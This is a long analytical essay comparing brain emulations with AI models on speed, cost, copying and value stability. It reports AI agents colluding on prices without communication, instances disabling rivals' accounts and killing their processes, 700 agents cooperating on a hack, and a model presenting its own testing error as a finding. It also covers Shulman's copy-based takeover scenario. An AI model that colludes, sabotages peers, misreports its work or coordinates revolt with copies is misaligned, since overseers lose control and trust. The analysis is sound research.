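None of the simulations below is an emulation of an individual, but they show what current hardware can do.

| Simulation | Neurons | Hardware | Speed compared with a living brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square millimetre of cortex | 77,000 | 4 AI accelerators | 22.7 times faster |
| Fruit-fly brain | 140,000 | 12 brain-inspired chips | From 18 times faster to 6 times slower |
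| Fruit-fly brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 1 reprogrammable chip | 1.15 times faster |
| Mouse cortex | Nearly 10 million | Fugaku supercomputer | 32 times slower |
| Simplified model of human size | 86 billion | 14,012 graphics chips | 65 to 119 times slower |

In 2019 researchers ran the same model of the patch of cortex at the speed of living tissue, and by 2023 another group had reached 20 times that speed. The 2026 record is only about a tenth faster than the 2023 one. Modellers would like to reach 100 times the speed of living tissue, because studying learning requires simulating hours or days of brain activity. The fastest simulation of this standard model is still well short of a thousandfold speedup, and it covers about a millionth as many neurons as a human brain.

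Fly simulations run fastest when few neurons are firing. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran a fly's wiring map on Intel chips that do little work unless signals arrive. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) fitted onto one inexpensive chip a larger map that includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. To make it fit, Ye had to store each neuron's state less precisely. Only 42 percent of the signals then matched the full-precision version exactly, although overall activity remained very similar. That may be good enough for a model of a typical fly, but nobody knows whether the same loss of precision would change an emulated person's character.

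Work on flies also shows how much a fast simulation can leave out. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Its brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A few of those neurons signal the body to turn, walk or groom, and separately trained software computes the leg movements. The company acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

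A mind that couldn't form new memories would gain little power from 1,000 subjective years, because it couldn't build on anything it had worked out. Feng and colleagues' human-sized model doesn't learn. To save computer memory, it regenerates its connections from random numbers whenever it needs them. An emulation couldn't do that, because its connections would have to match a particular person's and change as that person learned.

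Simulations of larger brains run more slowly. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) announced the mouse simulation, which covers the whole cortex and its 26 billion connections. Liarokapis (2025), in *Simulation of How Brain Works*, reports that one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. Each simulated neuron has several interacting parts, which makes it more realistic than the simple neurons in most large simulations. Realistic models can be much slower than this. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a detailed model of one area of a rat's cortex needs about six days to simulate ten minutes on clusters with 120 processors, roughly 860 times slower than the rat.

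For the human-sized model in the table, *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that each second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired seven times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) adds that memory mostly determined how many neurons each chip could hold. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does. Simulations are still far faster than they were in 2005, when, according to the roadmap, a simulation of 100 billion neurons on 27 processors took 50 days to produce one second of activity.

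BrainScaleS-2, a brain-inspired chip developed at Heidelberg University, uses analogue circuits that behave like neurons but run about 1,000 times faster. But Schöfmann and colleagues point out that each chip has only 131,072 connections, so even their patch of cortex would need more than 2,000 chips. A brain with 100 trillion connections would need about 760 million. Analogue circuits also can't pause for a late message as software can, so the network between the chips would have to keep up at 1,000 times human speed.

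Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to run at close to human speed, because researchers tend to choose models that fit the computers they have. Running at 1,000 times human speed would take far more or much better hardware. To reach that speed, the simplified human-sized model would have to run 65,000 times faster than it did on 14,012 graphics chips. If speed rose in proportion to hardware, that would take about 900 million of the same chips.

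Waiting for better computers may be more realistic. The roadmap estimated that the computing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years. At that rate, a 65,000-fold improvement would take 18 to 31 years, so affordable processors could be ready by the time anyone can emulate a human brain. But cheaper processors would not make messages arrive sooner. A microsecond per hop is already too slow for 1,000 times human speed unless designers can keep the most urgent signals off the network.

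## How fast AI systems think now and what more speed costs

Processors running language models spend most of their time waiting for data, a problem similar to the one that slows brain simulations. The models still write much faster than people talk, and companies sell extra speed at published prices.

### How a language model writes

A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. To produce each token, a computer turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through the model's layers in order. A large model may have about a hundred layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by large tables of weights, the values the model learned in training. The last layer gives every possible next token a score. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

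Each layer needs the result of the layer before it, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. A computer can read a long question quickly because it has all the tokens from the start and can process them together, but it has to write the answer one token at a time.

Memory speed usually limits how fast a large model produces tokens. The model's weights don't fit beside the processors, so the chip has to fetch them from separate memory for every token. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights per token, stored at one byte each, and the memory delivers 8 trillion bytes per second. Fetching the weights takes 12.5 milliseconds, which allows 80 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes about two calculations per weight, so an accelerator that does 10¹⁵ calculations per second would finish it in 0.2 milliseconds.

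In this example, doubling the memory bandwidth (the rate at which memory delivers data) would nearly double the speed, but faster arithmetic would hardly help. The software developer Alderson expects the next generation of accelerators to more than double output speeds through their memory alone.

Engineers can also split the weights among several chips, so that each fetches only its own share, but the chips must then exchange results at every layer. A small model can draft the next few tokens for the large model to check in one pass, which saves time when the draft is mostly right. Cerebras builds very large chips with much more memory beside the processors.

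### The dispute over clock speed

A popular argument for fast AI compares a chip's clock speed with a neuron's firing rate, without accounting for any of this. The clock ticks about a billion times a second and a synapse typically fires between one and 100 times a second, so AI would seem to think at least ten million times faster than people.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a 2024 forum post, explains why clock speed is a misleading measure. A chip does nothing useful in a single clock tick. On the A100, a common AI chip at the time, reaching even the nearest memory took about 30 ticks, and the smallest matrix multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently took about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers needs at least 200 multiplications in a row for each token. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications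 would take about 20 milliseconds, so the model would produce about 50 tokens per second.

The post was right about clocks, but 50 tokens per second was the speed of an efficiently used chip, not a physical limit. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second. To reach that speed, an owner would have to spread the model over so many chips that each did only a tiny part of the work, and the chips would have to communicate with almost no delay.

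The post also compares total computation. It estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations per second, while a language model of that period needed 10¹¹ to 10¹² per token. A computer as powerful as a brain could therefore have run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. The post concludes that language models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense and recommends comparing total computation instead of speed.

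Total computation is a reasonable guide to how much work all the world's AI systems can do together, but we can't use it to predict who will finish first when each step has to wait for the previous one. The figure for the brain also describes activity inside the brain, and a simpler process might produce the same answers with much less computation.

A commenter who works on AI chips replied that engineers could give every weight its own multiplier. For a model with 175 billion weights, that would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, the chip that followed the A100. At $30,000 per H100, the silicon would cost about $9 billion. The commenter estimated that the machine could run one to two million times faster than a brain. Another commenter objected that light takes too long to cross a machine that big, and that later layers would still have to wait for earlier ones. The first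 answered that engineers could use thousands of separate chips with optical links. At the time, though, a faster model would only have gone wrong sooner, and the first commenter said nobody would build the machine soon.

In 2025, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a broader case for fast models in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*. Gwern started from a test in which Cerebras chips ran a model with 70 billion weights at 1,500 tokens per second and finished a task in 1.5 seconds. Gwern guessed that the same task could eventually be done 150 times faster, in about 10 milliseconds.

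Some of Gwern's ten suggestions would let models produce each token faster, for example by running chips at higher clock speeds or building one model's weights permanently into the hardware. Others would reduce the number of tokens. Programming languages designed for AI could be much terser, and developers could train models to reason in fewer steps. A model could also prepare for a user's most likely answers while it waited for the real one.

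These suggestions show that nothing fundamental keeps models near today's speeds, but the 10 milliseconds is only a guess, and it depends on using a much smaller model. Gwern imagines halving a model about a dozen times, to roughly one four-thousandth of its original size. Running ten small models in parallel and keeping the best answer would recover some of the lost quality, but nobody has shown that it would recover enough.

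### Converting tokens into human speed

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens per second. By that measure, a model that writes 100 tokens per second has a speedup factor of 30, and one that writes 1,000 has a factor of 300. Other human activities could also serve as the standard. Claude Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable public model in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed it at 62.2 tokens per second.

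| Human activity | Tokens per second | Apparent speedup of a model at 62.2 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 250 words a minute | 5.6 | 11 |
| Speaking 150 words a minute | 3.3 | 19 |
| Typing one word a second | 1.3 | 47 |
| Writing 1,000 finished words in an eight-hour day | 0.046 | 1,300 |

The last row includes the writer's thinking, so a fair comparison has to include the model's thinking too. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, often write far more tokens for themselves than for the user. If a task takes a person *t* seconds, and takes a model *N* tokens at *r* tokens per second, then the speedup factor for that task is

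*t* × *r* / *N*.

A person takes 40 seconds to speak a 100-word answer. At 100 tokens per second, a model writes the same answer in 1.3 seconds, about 30 times faster. If the model reasons first and uses ten times as many tokens in total, it takes 13 seconds, about three times faster than the person.

This formula would be more useful if *N* rose in step with *t*, and there is some evidence that it does. In 2025 Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven types. They timed the people to the millisecond but counted the models' tokens, because a model's time depends heavily on its hardware. According to the McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking*, problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic was the easiest type for both. The most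 demanding type was puzzles that require working out how one coloured grid turns into another, then applying the same change to a new grid. The preprint, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, reports that the pattern held both between types of problem and among problems of the same type.

That is a correlation, so it can't be used to convert tokens into seconds of human thinking. Suppose a puzzle takes a person one minute and a model 3,000 tokens. At 62 tokens per second, the model needs 48 seconds and is only slightly faster than the person. At 750 tokens per second, it needs four seconds and is 15 times faster. Another model that solves the same puzzle with 300 tokens would be about 12 times faster than the person at the lower speed and 150 times faster at the higher one.

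Many models also let users change the number of tokens by setting how much effort the model puts into reasoning. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested two open models at three effort levels and found that the setting did not affect how well token counts tracked human times. The same model can therefore match the pattern of human effort equally well at different speeds. Hu and Wang also mention a debate about whether the match reflects real similarities in how people and models reason, or only how wordy the models are.

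Models don't always use more tokens when a question needs more work, either. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test of ten reasoning models, most of which used more tokens on harder versions of a task. But when researchers joined two mathematics problems into one question, no model used close to as many tokens as it had used on the two separately. A speedup factor measured on short problems may therefore be wrong for a long job made up of many such problems.

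### Speeds and prices in late 2026

Leading models usually write between 50 and 100 tokens per second. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in summer 2026. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the new model writes up to 30 percent faster than Fable 5.1. That would be up to 81 tokens per second.

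Specialised chips are much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, could write up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, up to 14 times its standard speed. Only a small group of customers could use this mode. In Gwern's example from 2025, Cerebras chips ran a much weaker model only twice as fast.

Some smaller models are even faster. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Mercury 2 fastest, at 939 tokens per second. Mercury 2 avoids some of the waiting by refining many tokens at once instead of writing them strictly in order. Alderson mentions a demonstration model that exceeds 10,000 tokens per second.

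| Model | Output tokens per second | Compared with human speech |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 16 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Up to 81 | Up to 24 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 in fast mode | Up to about 200 | Up to 61 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode | Up to 750 | Up to 225 times |
| Mercury 2 | 939 | 282 times |

The fast mode in the third row costs twice as much per token as standard mode. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a standard price of $40 per million output tokens and a fast-mode price of $80 for up to 2.5 times the speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a fast mode at $100 per million output tokens, also double its standard price.

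If Fable 5.2 wrote continuously at the speeds in the table, an hour of output would cost about $12 in standard mode and $58 in fast mode, not counting what it read. Fast mode gives the buyer 2.5 times as much thinking in that hour for five times the money. Hanson expected a year of an emulation's thinking to cost about the same however fast it ran, but the same amount of thinking by Fable 5.2 costs twice as much in fast mode.

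These are prices, and Anthropic's own costs may differ, but fast modes have a technical reason to cost more. A provider normally fetches the weights once and uses them for many customers' requests at the same time. Serving fewer customers together makes each answer faster but more expensive. But Alderson expects very good models to reach 500 tokens per second at reasonable prices in 2027.

### From faster writing to finished work

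An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Even an agent that writes very quickly can spend most of its time waiting for its tools. In Alderson's rough example of one turn of an agent's work, the model writes for 40 seconds, its tools run for 15 and a person reviews the result for 10. The first two rows of the table are his, and the others extend his example to faster models.

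| Output tokens per second | Writing | Tools and review | Whole turn | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 seconds | 25 seconds | 65 seconds | 1 |
| 250 | 8 seconds | 25 seconds | 33 seconds | 2.0 |
| 750 | 2.7 seconds | 25 seconds | 27.7 seconds | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 seconds | 25 seconds | 25.2 seconds | 2.6 |

Amdahl's law applies here too. A model 200 times faster makes the turn only 2.6 times faster, and removing the human reviewer would raise the limit to 4.3 times. An agent that works mostly by reasoning, for example on a mathematics problem, would gain much more. OpenAI describes an intermediate case in its Ultrafast announcement. The company's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and OpenAI expects Ultrafast to let them do this several times in one working day.

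Models can also finish sooner by using fewer tokens. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scores higher, at 72.6 percent against 65.7. According to APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models, OpenAI reports that Astra uses about 70 percent fewer tokens than Sol on equivalent tasks. Each Astra token costs 2.5 times as much, so the same task would cost about a quarter less. This is better value than a fast mode, but a buyer has to wait for someone to develop a better model.

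A model that writes slowly can still save its users time. Alderson found Fable 5 so slow that he went back to Opus, an older and less capable Claude model. But METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that Fable 5 saved people time on a difficult task. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for training AI. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The study was a small pilot with one task, and it compared two AI models rather than AI with unaided people.

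The speedup is far larger on some long tasks. According to *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026), Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians who began the same task in 2024 had expected it to take years, so the speedup in calendar time is at least several hundredfold. Some of that may come from many copies of the model working in parallel, and Fable 5.2 could also build on a large library of mathematics that people had already made machine-checkable. The task suited AI unusually well because a computer could check each step immediately, without waiting for a person.

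### When fast work is not good enough

For most jobs, no program can check the result, and a quick answer may be wrong. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades them by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of those standards on average. They counted this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

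In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Epoch does use AI to make basic charts, one of the tasks in the original set, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models in November, and again none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A fast model has time for many attempts at a task, but that helps only if the model or a person can tell which attempt is best.

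Checking and repairs can use up most of the time that a fast model saves. Suppose that a job takes a person *h* minutes, that a model does it in *a* minutes and a person checks it in *c*, and that the result is acceptable with probability *p*. If the person does every unacceptable job again from the beginning, the average time is

*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*.

If a model finishes a person's four-hour job in ten minutes, it is 24 times faster than the person. If checking the result takes another half an hour, the whole process is six times faster when every result is acceptable. When only four in five are acceptable and a person has to redo the rest, the process is 2.7 times faster, and even a model that finished instantly would raise that only to 3.1. If fewer than one result in six were acceptable, using the model would take longer than having the person do all the work.

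### Why an AI has no single speedup factor

An emulation would do arithmetic, write letters and play chess all at the same multiple of human speed, but an AI's speedup varies from task to task. A commenter on the 2024 post pointed out that computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times faster than people, but language models at the time wrote only about 20 times faster than a quick typist.

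Another commenter there claimed that whenever AI has managed a task at all, it has done it far faster than people. Chess is a counterexample. In 1997 ordinary computers needed far more time than the best human players to play as well, and Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov that year, was a supercomputer. The claim is also partly circular, because people seldom say AI has mastered a task until it can do the task reasonably quickly.

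Making an AI faster can also change what it can do. Faster hardware would not change an emulation's abilities, but an AI's owner often gets more speed by choosing a smaller model or a lower effort setting. Mowshowitz quotes advice from an Anthropic blog that a faster setup may miss more. For work where mistakes take a long time to fix, the faster setup could take longer overall.

In some contests, though, speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. Gwern's example is a robot hand that wins every game of rock-paper-scissors without understanding people, because a high-speed camera lets it see the opponent's move and respond before the throw is over. Trading firms can similarly profit from being a tiny fraction of a second faster than their rivals. An AI that fails at planning a research project could still win contests like these, and its average speed across many tasks would not show which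 ones it could win.

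## What copying adds to speed in each case

If Hanson is right that an emulation's cost rises in proportion to its speed, hardware that runs one emulation at 1,000 times human speed could instead run about 1,000 copies of it at human speed. Both arrangements would produce the same amount of thinking each day, but the single fast mind would usually finish a given job sooner.

### One fast mind or many slower ones

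Suppose a job contains *S* days of serial work and *P* days of parallel work, which copies can share. With *N* copies running at *k* times human speed, the job takes

(*S* + *P*/*N*) / *k* days.

The table shows four ways to use the same hardware on a job that would take one person 100 days, 20 of them serial.

| Copies | Speedup factor of each | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.4 hours |
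| 10 | 100 | 6.7 hours |
| 100 | 10 | 2.1 days |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20.1 days |

A thousand copies at human speed need less than two hours for the parallel work, but the serial steps still take 20 days. If the hardware limits *N* × *k* to a total of *H*, the job takes (*NS* + *P*)/*H*, so every extra copy makes it take longer unless there is no serial work.

A fast mind can also do the work of many people. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation could hold 100 telephone calls at once and have ten subjective seconds for each caller in every real second, though it might struggle to keep the conversations separate.

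Copies are more useful when speed reaches a limit or costs extra. Network delays on a supercomputer like LineShine would keep an emulation below about 930 times human speed, so hardware beyond what that speed requires could only run more copies. AI buyers already pay extra for speed. Claude Fable 5.2 writes up to 2.5 times as fast in fast mode as in standard mode, but for the hourly price of one fast copy, a buyer could run five standard copies.

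If one standard copy needs 100 days for the job in the table, five would finish it in 36 days and a single fast copy in 40. The fast copy would finish sooner than the five if more than a quarter of the work were serial. The buyer could cut the time to 24 days by using fast mode for the serial steps and five standard copies for the rest.

### The memory each copy needs

Extra copies of an AI model need little extra chip time because they all use the same weights, which a chip fetches once for a whole batch of requests. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives figures for the H100 which imply that the chip could do the arithmetic for about 295 requests in the time it takes to fetch the weights. Until the batch reaches that size, adding a short request hardly slows the others.

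Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates how much speed an owner could gain by giving up those extra copies. In his model, 54 H100 chips running the language model DeepSeek-V3 can efficiently serve 247 requests at once, at 116 tokens per second each. An owner who served only one request could run it at no more than 215 tokens per second. That takes only 14 chips, and with more than 14 the chips would lose more time exchanging results than they saved. The owner would therefore give up 246 copies to make the remaining one less than twice as fast, though specialised chips can go faster. Hanson's emulations, by contrast, could use the same hardware to run either faster or in more copies.

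Each AI instance also needs its own memory for a cache of intermediate results from all the text it has read and written so far, which saves it from reprocessing that text for every new token. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, Singh gives 140 gigabytes (GB) for the weights and a third of a megabyte of cache for each token. After 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the cache is 42 GB. The chip has to read every instance's cache separately, so batching saves much less on long jobs.

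An emulation's memories and skills are in its connections, which change as it learns. Each copy therefore eventually needs its own full set.

| Mind | Memory that copies share | Memory for each copy | Total for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B after 1,000 tokens | 140 GB | 0.33 GB | 470 GB |
| Llama 3 70B after 128,000 tokens | 140 GB | 42 GB | 42,000 GB |
| Emulation | Little, once the copies diverge | 600,000 GB | 600 million GB |

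The last row assumes 100 trillion connections at six bytes each. Five bytes record which of 86 billion neurons a connection reaches, and one records its strength. A more detailed emulation would need more memory. Willison (2026) notes that people have run AI models with a trillion weights on two desktop computers that each have 512 GB of memory and cost $10,000. Just holding one emulation in memory would take about 1,200 of those computers, which would cost $12 million.

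New copies of an emulation could save memory by sharing one set of connections and storing only their own changes. AI software already does this when it splits one instance into several mid-task. Emulations would gradually lose the saving as they learned, at a rate that depends on how many connections a brain changes in a day of learning.

Copying an emulation to other machines over a single link that carries 12.5 GB per second would take 13 hours, or a year and a half of subjective time at 1,000 times human speed. If 1,000 machines each held part of the emulation and sent their parts at the same time, copying would take 48 seconds.

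### Pooling what copies learn

If two copies of an emulation spent a year on different work, their neural connections would change in different ways, and nobody knows how to combine both sets of changes in one brain. The copies could teach each other by talking and writing, but that would take both of them subjective time. An owner could instead duplicate the more useful copy, but would lose whatever the other had learned.

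Today's language models don't change their weights while they work. An instance keeps what it learns during a job in its cache and in any notes it writes. Other instances can read those notes very quickly. The developer can later train the shared weights on records of many instances' work, so that every new instance benefits. Training can also use many copies of a model, which work on different examples and combine their changes after each step. This is possible because all the copies start each step with the same weights. Emulations that had lived apart for a year would lack this common starting point.

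An emulation has one advantage, which is that it keeps what it learns without being retrained. What an AI instance learns during a job is lost when the job ends, unless the instance or its developer has recorded it.

### Shulman's argument about superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that easy copying would produce superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group.

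His argument starts with worker fatigue. An owner could save an emulation's state when it was at its best, make a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. If an emulation would otherwise work for only eight subjective hours in every 24, using only rested copies would triple the work done on the same hardware. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective hour lasts 3.6 seconds, so a single job that used a new copy every subjective hour would create and delete 24,000 copies a day.

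Most people would presumably try to avoid being deleted, so emulations that accepted deletion would have an advantage. A group of them could also improve faster by teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keeping the best and deleting the rest. It could also try software changes that imitate drugs or brain surgery, although Shulman expects most of these to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill.

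Competition would then favour these groups. Once wages fell close to the cost of hardware, even a small advantage would let a group outbid self-interested emulations for the computers they needed to exist. A country could ban such groups, but in an economy that doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed them might soon have most of the world's economic and military power.

Resets would keep the members loyal. The group could test a saved emulation in staged situations, inspect its software, and then fill an army, a police force and a civil service with copies of it. The group would replace each copy before that copy's values had time to change. Shulman suggests there could be one such copy for every other resident. Such a government could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, but it could also be a permanent totalitarian state.

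A superorganism might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy the enemy but kill 90 percent of the attacker's own population. Self-interested emulations would be horrified by those odds, but the superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies.

Human origin would not necessarily prevent any of this. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if their body is destroyed and an identical one built elsewhere. Someone who thinks this way might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept it for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. A group would need only one suitable person, because it could copy that person as many times as it liked.

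### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that emulations could get most of these benefits from property, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and live only as long as it could pay to. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from copies of other people, so applying the same rights among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

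Hanson also thinks shared values are difficult to maintain. Values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, so copies that adapt to different work may come to want different things. Replacing them all with one standard version would prevent this, but that version would probably be worse at each job than a specialist. He points out that values are more unified within a brain than within a family, and within a firm than within a nation. He accepts that copies of the same highly trained worker would coordinate a bit better, but sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

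The stronger of his two objections is that a reset preserves loyalty by erasing experience. Shulman answers that the group could save a new state after a copy has learned its task, but that state would include any change in values that came with the learning, so the group would have to test it again. Frequent resets would badly disrupt a research laboratory. Guards and soldiers could do routine work with much less new experience, and they are the copies whose loyalty a ruler would need most.

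Contracts are a weaker answer because a copy might change its mind when its money runs out. Someone would then have to enforce the contract, and in a conflict between countries there may be nobody to do so.

### Whether the argument is stronger for AI

AI systems already work much as Shulman describes. New instances start from the same saved weights, and developers can end them without first finding a person who accepts deletion. Hanson's objection about specialists is also weaker for AI because training can add the experience of many instances to the shared weights.

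It is less clear that AI instances would be loyal to one another. Experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) show that instances of one model often behave alike. When 30 agents started work on a computer game, 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. In a pricing game, agents that were each supposed to maximise their own profit agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel between them, they still matched one another's public prices to the penny.

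But instances of the same model also fought. Anthropic told three of them to translate a program into different languages on a shared machine, without telling any of them about the others. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce.

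Sharing the same weights did not unite these agents when their instructions conflicted. An owner who gave every instance compatible instructions could avoid this problem, and might get something close to Shulman's uniform workforce without selecting for self-sacrifice. Agents can also cooperate on something their owner never approved. The Irish Times' *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack* (August 2026) described a large group of agents that did this.

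Copies also have the same faults. A human conspirator has to find other people who agree, any of whom might refuse or inform the authorities, but a copy willing to join a revolt could expect most of the other copies to be willing too. This is also true of emulations, at least until they diverge, so a mistake in testing one saved state could affect a whole army of copies.

### What large teams of AI agents achieve

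Experiments with small teams of AI agents mostly support Amdahl's law, the formula for serial and parallel work. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave programming jobs to teams of up to five agents. The law limits five agents to 3.6 times the speed of one if 90 percent of the work is parallel, and to 1.2 times if only 20 percent is. Teams gained the most speed on the highly parallel jobs, though on average less than the law allows, and almost none on the most serial ones.

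Dividing up the work can also make the result worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same computing budget. The best team arrangement did 81 percent better than one agent on financial analysis, but every arrangement did 39 to 70 percent worse on a planning task with many dependent steps. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), one agent handling two conflicting requests for changes to a program succeeded 98 percent of the time. When two agents each handled one request without knowing about the other, they succeeded 38 percent of the time.

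Larger teams have to coordinate more. According to *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini completed 82 percent more tasks with 20 agents than with 10, but some other models lost more than half of their efficiency. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested teams of up to 32 agents building web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of around eight, and more in larger teams. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications, so eight isn't necessarily the best team size.

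Much larger teams have still done remarkable work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, settling a question open for about 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the effort at 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working for 100 years. Copies are probably well suited to searching for a proof, because they can try different approaches separately and a computer can check the result.

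Searching for security flaws is similar. Anthropic had 45 agents share a forum while searching 15 software projects, and they found 266 flaws. Agents that worked separately found 21, but they used about a quarter as many tokens and searched fewer places. Both groups found about the same number of flaws per token in the places they both searched. They had only 12 flaws in common, so cooperation seems to have changed where the agents looked more than how efficiently they searched. Even so, a mind that wanted to steal computing time would gain a lot from having many copies search at once.

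Naam (2026) concludes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents help more with speed than with problems that are too hard for one agent. He says OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Epoch AI is more optimistic in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, because it expects that most economically important tasks can be divided into parts that need little shared information. Naam's point matters most for research that depends on a few new ideas, while Epoch AI's matters most for replacing a large workforce.

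### Consent to copying, pausing and deletion

Nobody knows how the law would treat an emulation. If it counted as a person, deleting it could be killing, and pausing it could be a form of imprisonment. The emulation wouldn't experience the pause, but it would lose touch with everyone who kept running. If its colleagues ran at 1,000 times human speed, pausing it for one calendar year would put it 1,000 subjective years behind them.

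Hanson's contracts rely on consent the original gives before being copied. The copy would remember agreeing, but it would have a life of its own to lose, while the original might carry on unharmed. Courts don't enforce contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery, and they might refuse to enforce these too.

Objections to copying an AI model mostly come from the company that owns it and concern copyright, contracts or security. People who think AI systems may have interests could also object on the model's behalf, but a developer doesn't need a model's consent to start a thousand instances or shut them down.

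Legal protection could therefore push emulation projects towards speed and away from copying. If the law required every copy to keep running, an owner who made a new copy for each short task would soon be running thousands, and would do better with one fast emulation. If the law allowed owners to store copies instead of deleting them, short-lived copies would again be practical, especially if owners saved only how each copy differed from the original.

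Requiring consent would not rule out superorganisms either. Projects would have to look for people who didn't mind being copied and deleted, and Shulman expects superorganisms to be made from such people.

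## Whether values last at high speed and under great power

Shulman's superorganisms would keep replacing their members because a mind may change as it runs. A single trusted emulation may change too. Anyone who feels safe because it copies a kind person is assuming that the kindness will survive the copying, later improvements, centuries of thinking and a great deal of power.

### What copying and editing could lose

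People can lose much of their feeling for others and remain intelligent. In *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six people with damage to an area low in the front of the brain that is important for social emotions. Their intelligence was normal, but they were more willing than other people to approve of killing someone with their own hands to save a larger number of people.

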